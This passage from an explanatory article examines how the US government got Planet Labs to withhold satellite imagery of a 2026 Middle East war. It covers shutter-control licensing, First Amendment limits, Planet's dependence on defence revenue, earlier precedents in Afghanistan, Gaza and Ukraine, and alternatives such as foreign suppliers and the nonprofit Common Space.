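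A defender of the April request could answer that the tiers are based on what is on the market in general. A foreign company may offer similar pictures but refuse to sell them to Iran, or deliver them late. Restricting American images could still put Iran at some disadvantage, even if the images belong in Tier 1.

It is unclear which tier Planet's satellites are in. Officials compare both resolution and how often a system can photograph the same place. Airbus and others match or beat Planet on resolution, but its daily coverage is harder to match, which is an argument for Tier 2 or 3. In its report to investors for February to April, Planet Labs (2026) warned that under its NOAA licences the government "has the right to interrupt service" or limit distribution when national security or foreign policy is affected. At least some of its licences therefore probably include shutter control, although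 companies tend to word such warnings broadly.

If Planet's satellites are in Tier 2 or 3, officials could have ordered the company to withhold images but chose to ask. If they are all in Tier 1, officials had no such power, and a request was the obvious alternative. Either way, a request was easier because it did not require a cabinet secretary to decide personally or a description of the interest at risk.

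### Why the First Amendment offers little protection

American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, in which the government stops a newspaper from publishing something. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that they would harm national security.

Shutter control applies earlier, so the newspaper never receives a picture to publish. The government gives the order to a satellite company, which accepted that possibility when it took its licence. CJR concludes that this arrangement largely protects such orders from a First Amendment challenge. No court has ruled on that conclusion, because the government has never formally issued an order. Planet might argue that it is a publisher too, since it releases images to the public under its own name. It could not easily use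 the Commerce Department's appeal process, which excludes matters involving military or foreign affairs.

A voluntary request is even harder to challenge than an order, because a court has nothing to strike down. The Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech. A newspaper suing over the April request would therefore need evidence that officials threatened Planet. Planet would be the best witness to a threat, but it called the request voluntary.

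Withholding the images had the same effect on readers as a government ban, which is the best reason to call it censorship. It was not censorship in the narrower sense of a legal ban on publication, and newspapers remained free to print any image they already had or could buy elsewhere.

### What the government asked for

Planet introduced the 96-hour delay on 6 March, four weeks before it reported any government request. It might have felt pressure to follow the advice of the government experts it consulted if their agencies also bought its images. Still, the simplest reading is that Planet made both March decisions itself, with some government influence.

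The April email instead describes a request to all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery in the designated Area of Interest". If Planet reported the request accurately, officials chose the area and the length of the restriction, and Planet chose whether to agree. Planet also decided which images to release as exceptions under managed access.

No agency has publicly explained the request. The Pentagon told Shakil that it did not comment on intelligence matters. When CJR asked about the restrictions in May, the Commerce Department, NOAA and two intelligence agencies declined to comment, and the National Security Council did not reply.

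Vantor said it had received no explicit request, possibly because it was already restricting images of the region. Its statement does not rule out an implied request. If Vantor received no request at all, Planet was wrong that the request had gone to every provider, perhaps because officials had told it so. BlackSky, another American operator, declined to comment to CJR, and three smaller ones did not respond. Among the companies that Reuters and CJR contacted, only Planet confirmed a government request.

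Kruczek nevertheless counts Vantor and BlackSky among the providers affected by the request, and writes that the government has used its authority "or its financial equivalent" in every significant military operation since 2001. The examples Kruczek gives are a purchase in 2001 and the request in 2026. Neither was an order, so they don't contradict CJR's finding that the government has never formally invoked shutter control.

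### Planet's income from governments

Kruczek and others suspect that Planet could not afford to refuse. Its accounts for the three months to 30 April 2026, which include most of the first month of the indefinite withhold, show how much it depends on military and intelligence customers.

| Type of customer | February–April 2025 | February–April 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence | $36.6 million | $61.4 million | 65% |
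| Civil government | $16.3 million | $16.2 million | 17% |
| Commercial | $13.3 million | $16.6 million | 18% |
| Total | $66.3 million | $94.2 million | 100% |

Defence and intelligence accounted for almost 90% of Planet's revenue growth over the year. The $94.2 million that Alta Grove reported as defence revenue was Planet's total revenue.

These customers are not all American. Planet earned $37.0 million, or 39% of its revenue, in North America, which includes Canada and private companies. If Planet assigns revenue to the customer's region, the US government provided less than 39% of its revenue, and at least $24 million of the defence revenue came from outside North America. Two customers accounted for 15% and 11% of revenue, but the accounts do not name them. The US government may well be Planet's largest customer, especially if all its agencies count as one, but these figures do not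 prove it.

Planet warned investors that a government that objected to "the capturing of certain sensitive imagery" might reduce its business with the company or cancel contracts. Government customers can often end a contract because they no longer want it. Planet also needs NOAA's approval for new licences and for changes to existing ones, so officials could cause it trouble without cancelling any contracts.

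Planet was pursuing more of this work before the war. It won a $12.8 million award from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to monitor shipping with AI, and in February it set up an advisory board on defence and intelligence. The Missile Defense Agency also chose it as one of the companies that can compete for work under its SHIELD programme. Kruczek mentions SHIELD's $151 billion ceiling, which limits the agency's total spending under the programme and is not a sum promised to Planet.

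This gave Planet a strong reason to agree, but it does not show that officials threatened the company or that it would otherwise have refused. Lawyers include warnings like the one about sensitive images to cover anything that might go wrong. Planet had already restricted images twice without reporting that anyone had asked it to, for reasons it may have sincerely believed. It also had about $730 million in cash and short-term investments, so it could have survived losing a large contract, although it was still making a loss.

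Withholding images also cost Planet relatively little, because it mainly affected customers who brought in little revenue. Marshall said that core customers kept immediate access. Newsrooms belong to the commercial group, which also includes farming companies and insurers and provides less than a fifth of Planet's revenue. Planet could therefore please its largest customers without losing many sales, and nobody had to threaten it. Withholding images did give competitors a selling point against Planet, but Marshall told investors that demand in the region was still excellent.

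The emails between Planet and the government would be better evidence than the accounts. They would support the charge of coercion if contracts or licences came up in them, or if Planet had first argued for a smaller area or an end date and then given in. The charge would fail if officials had only described a danger and Planet had proposed the terms itself.

### Earlier restrictions

The US government, satellite companies and Ukraine had each previously influenced who could see commercial satellite images. None of these cases involved shutter control.

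| Case | Who decided | Method | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2001 | US government | Bought exclusive rights | Everyone else |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Planet and Maxar | Delayed or limited releases | Ordinary customers |
| Ukraine, 2024 | Ukraine and unnamed companies | Signed an agreement | Some buyers of images of Ukraine |
| Ukraine, 2025 | US government | Suspended access to images it had bought | Ukraine |
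| Middle East, March 2026 | Planet | Delayed new images | Ordinary customers |
| Middle East, April 2026 | US government and Planet | Request and consent | Ordinary customers |

On 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began, a Pentagon mapping agency bought the sole rights to Ikonos's pictures of the country. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite with a resolution of one metre. The first payment was more than $1.9 million, and the arrangement lasted about five months. Reporters Without Borders called it "disguised censorship". But Space Imaging, which ran Ikonos, sold the rights willingly, so it had no reason to go to court.

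The government could not easily repeat its 2001 purchase, because it would now have to buy the output of hundreds of satellites from many companies. Officials had to decide in 2001 whether the secrecy was worth the price, but a request costs nothing, which makes it tempting to ask for more than is necessary.

The closest precedent for Planet's March delays is Gaza, where Planet and Maxar chose to restrict images themselves. According to the headline of a Defense One article cited by Kruczek, the US government would not tell companies to stop showing pictures of Gaza. If that was still its policy in early 2026, the April request was a clear change.

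In May 2024 Ukraine announced that satellite companies had agreed to its request to limit the distribution of images of its own territory, because Russia, which was attacking the country, might use them. Ukraine did not name the companies. The American request covered many other countries, including Iran, which the United States was bombing.

In 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that American agencies had paid for. This did not affect what the public could buy. Allies learned that they could lose such images overnight for political reasons, and Vantor and other companies then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites.

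### A plan from Congress

The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, according to the November coverage of Ballinger and Toombs's video. Published rules could improve on private requests if they required officials to give written reasons and set an end date. Rules attached to government contracts might also cover Tier 1 satellites, which shutter control does not cover.

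In 2020 the Commerce Department made the best argument against stricter rules when it found that earlier restrictions had arguably driven some operators abroad and encouraged foreign competition. American companies, for example, could not sell radar satellite images sharper than half a metre, while foreign competitors sold them at 24 centimetres. Rules linked to contracts would also give companies another reason to put the government's wishes ahead of those of other customers.

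### Suppliers outside the United States

Experts told CJR that the restrictions could push customers towards foreign suppliers. Governments were already moving that way, and Planet profits from it. In the first months of 2026, its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 86% higher than a year earlier. Sweden's armed forces signed a contract worth about $100 million for their own satellites. Planet also announced a Berlin factory that could eventually build 60 satellites a year, and presented it as a way for Europe to gain independent capacity (Planet Labs, *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin*, 2026).

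American licensing rules cover anyone who operates a satellite from the United States, and American citizens and companies that operate one anywhere. The operator is whoever makes the final decision about what the satellite photographs. A satellite that Planet builds in Berlin would therefore still be covered if Planet directed it from Germany, but might not be if the Swedish military directed it.

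Foreign suppliers also answer to their own governments. Airbus told CJR that it follows all applicable sanctions and export controls, but would not discuss its policy on images of the region. In Canada, distributors need special approval to supply images of certain areas from the French-built SPOT satellites to anyone except the governments of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Buying from several countries would make it harder for any one government to block images of a war, but Swedish or German military satellites will not necessarily help newspapers.

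Free public satellites are the other alternative, but the United States may soon provide less of their imagery. CJR reports that the Trump administration has defunded NASA's next Landsat mission and told the agency to study whether private companies could take it over. Researchers warned that this could expose Landsat to the same pressures Planet faces.

### Common Space

Common Space, Bill Greer's nonprofit satellite project, aims not to depend on government money. It still has to raise funds, find a country outside American control to operate from, and work out how to keep the images from people who would misuse them.

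Moving abroad may not avoid the licensing rules, which would still apply if an American had the final say over what the satellite photographed. One satellite also could not replace Planet's daily coverage, because its operator would have to choose between Gaza, Sudan and Iran on a given day.

Common Space would also have to decide, as Planet did in March, when a recent picture was too dangerous to publish. A nonprofit without defence contracts could face less suspicion about its motives, but it would probably have less information than Planet about the danger.
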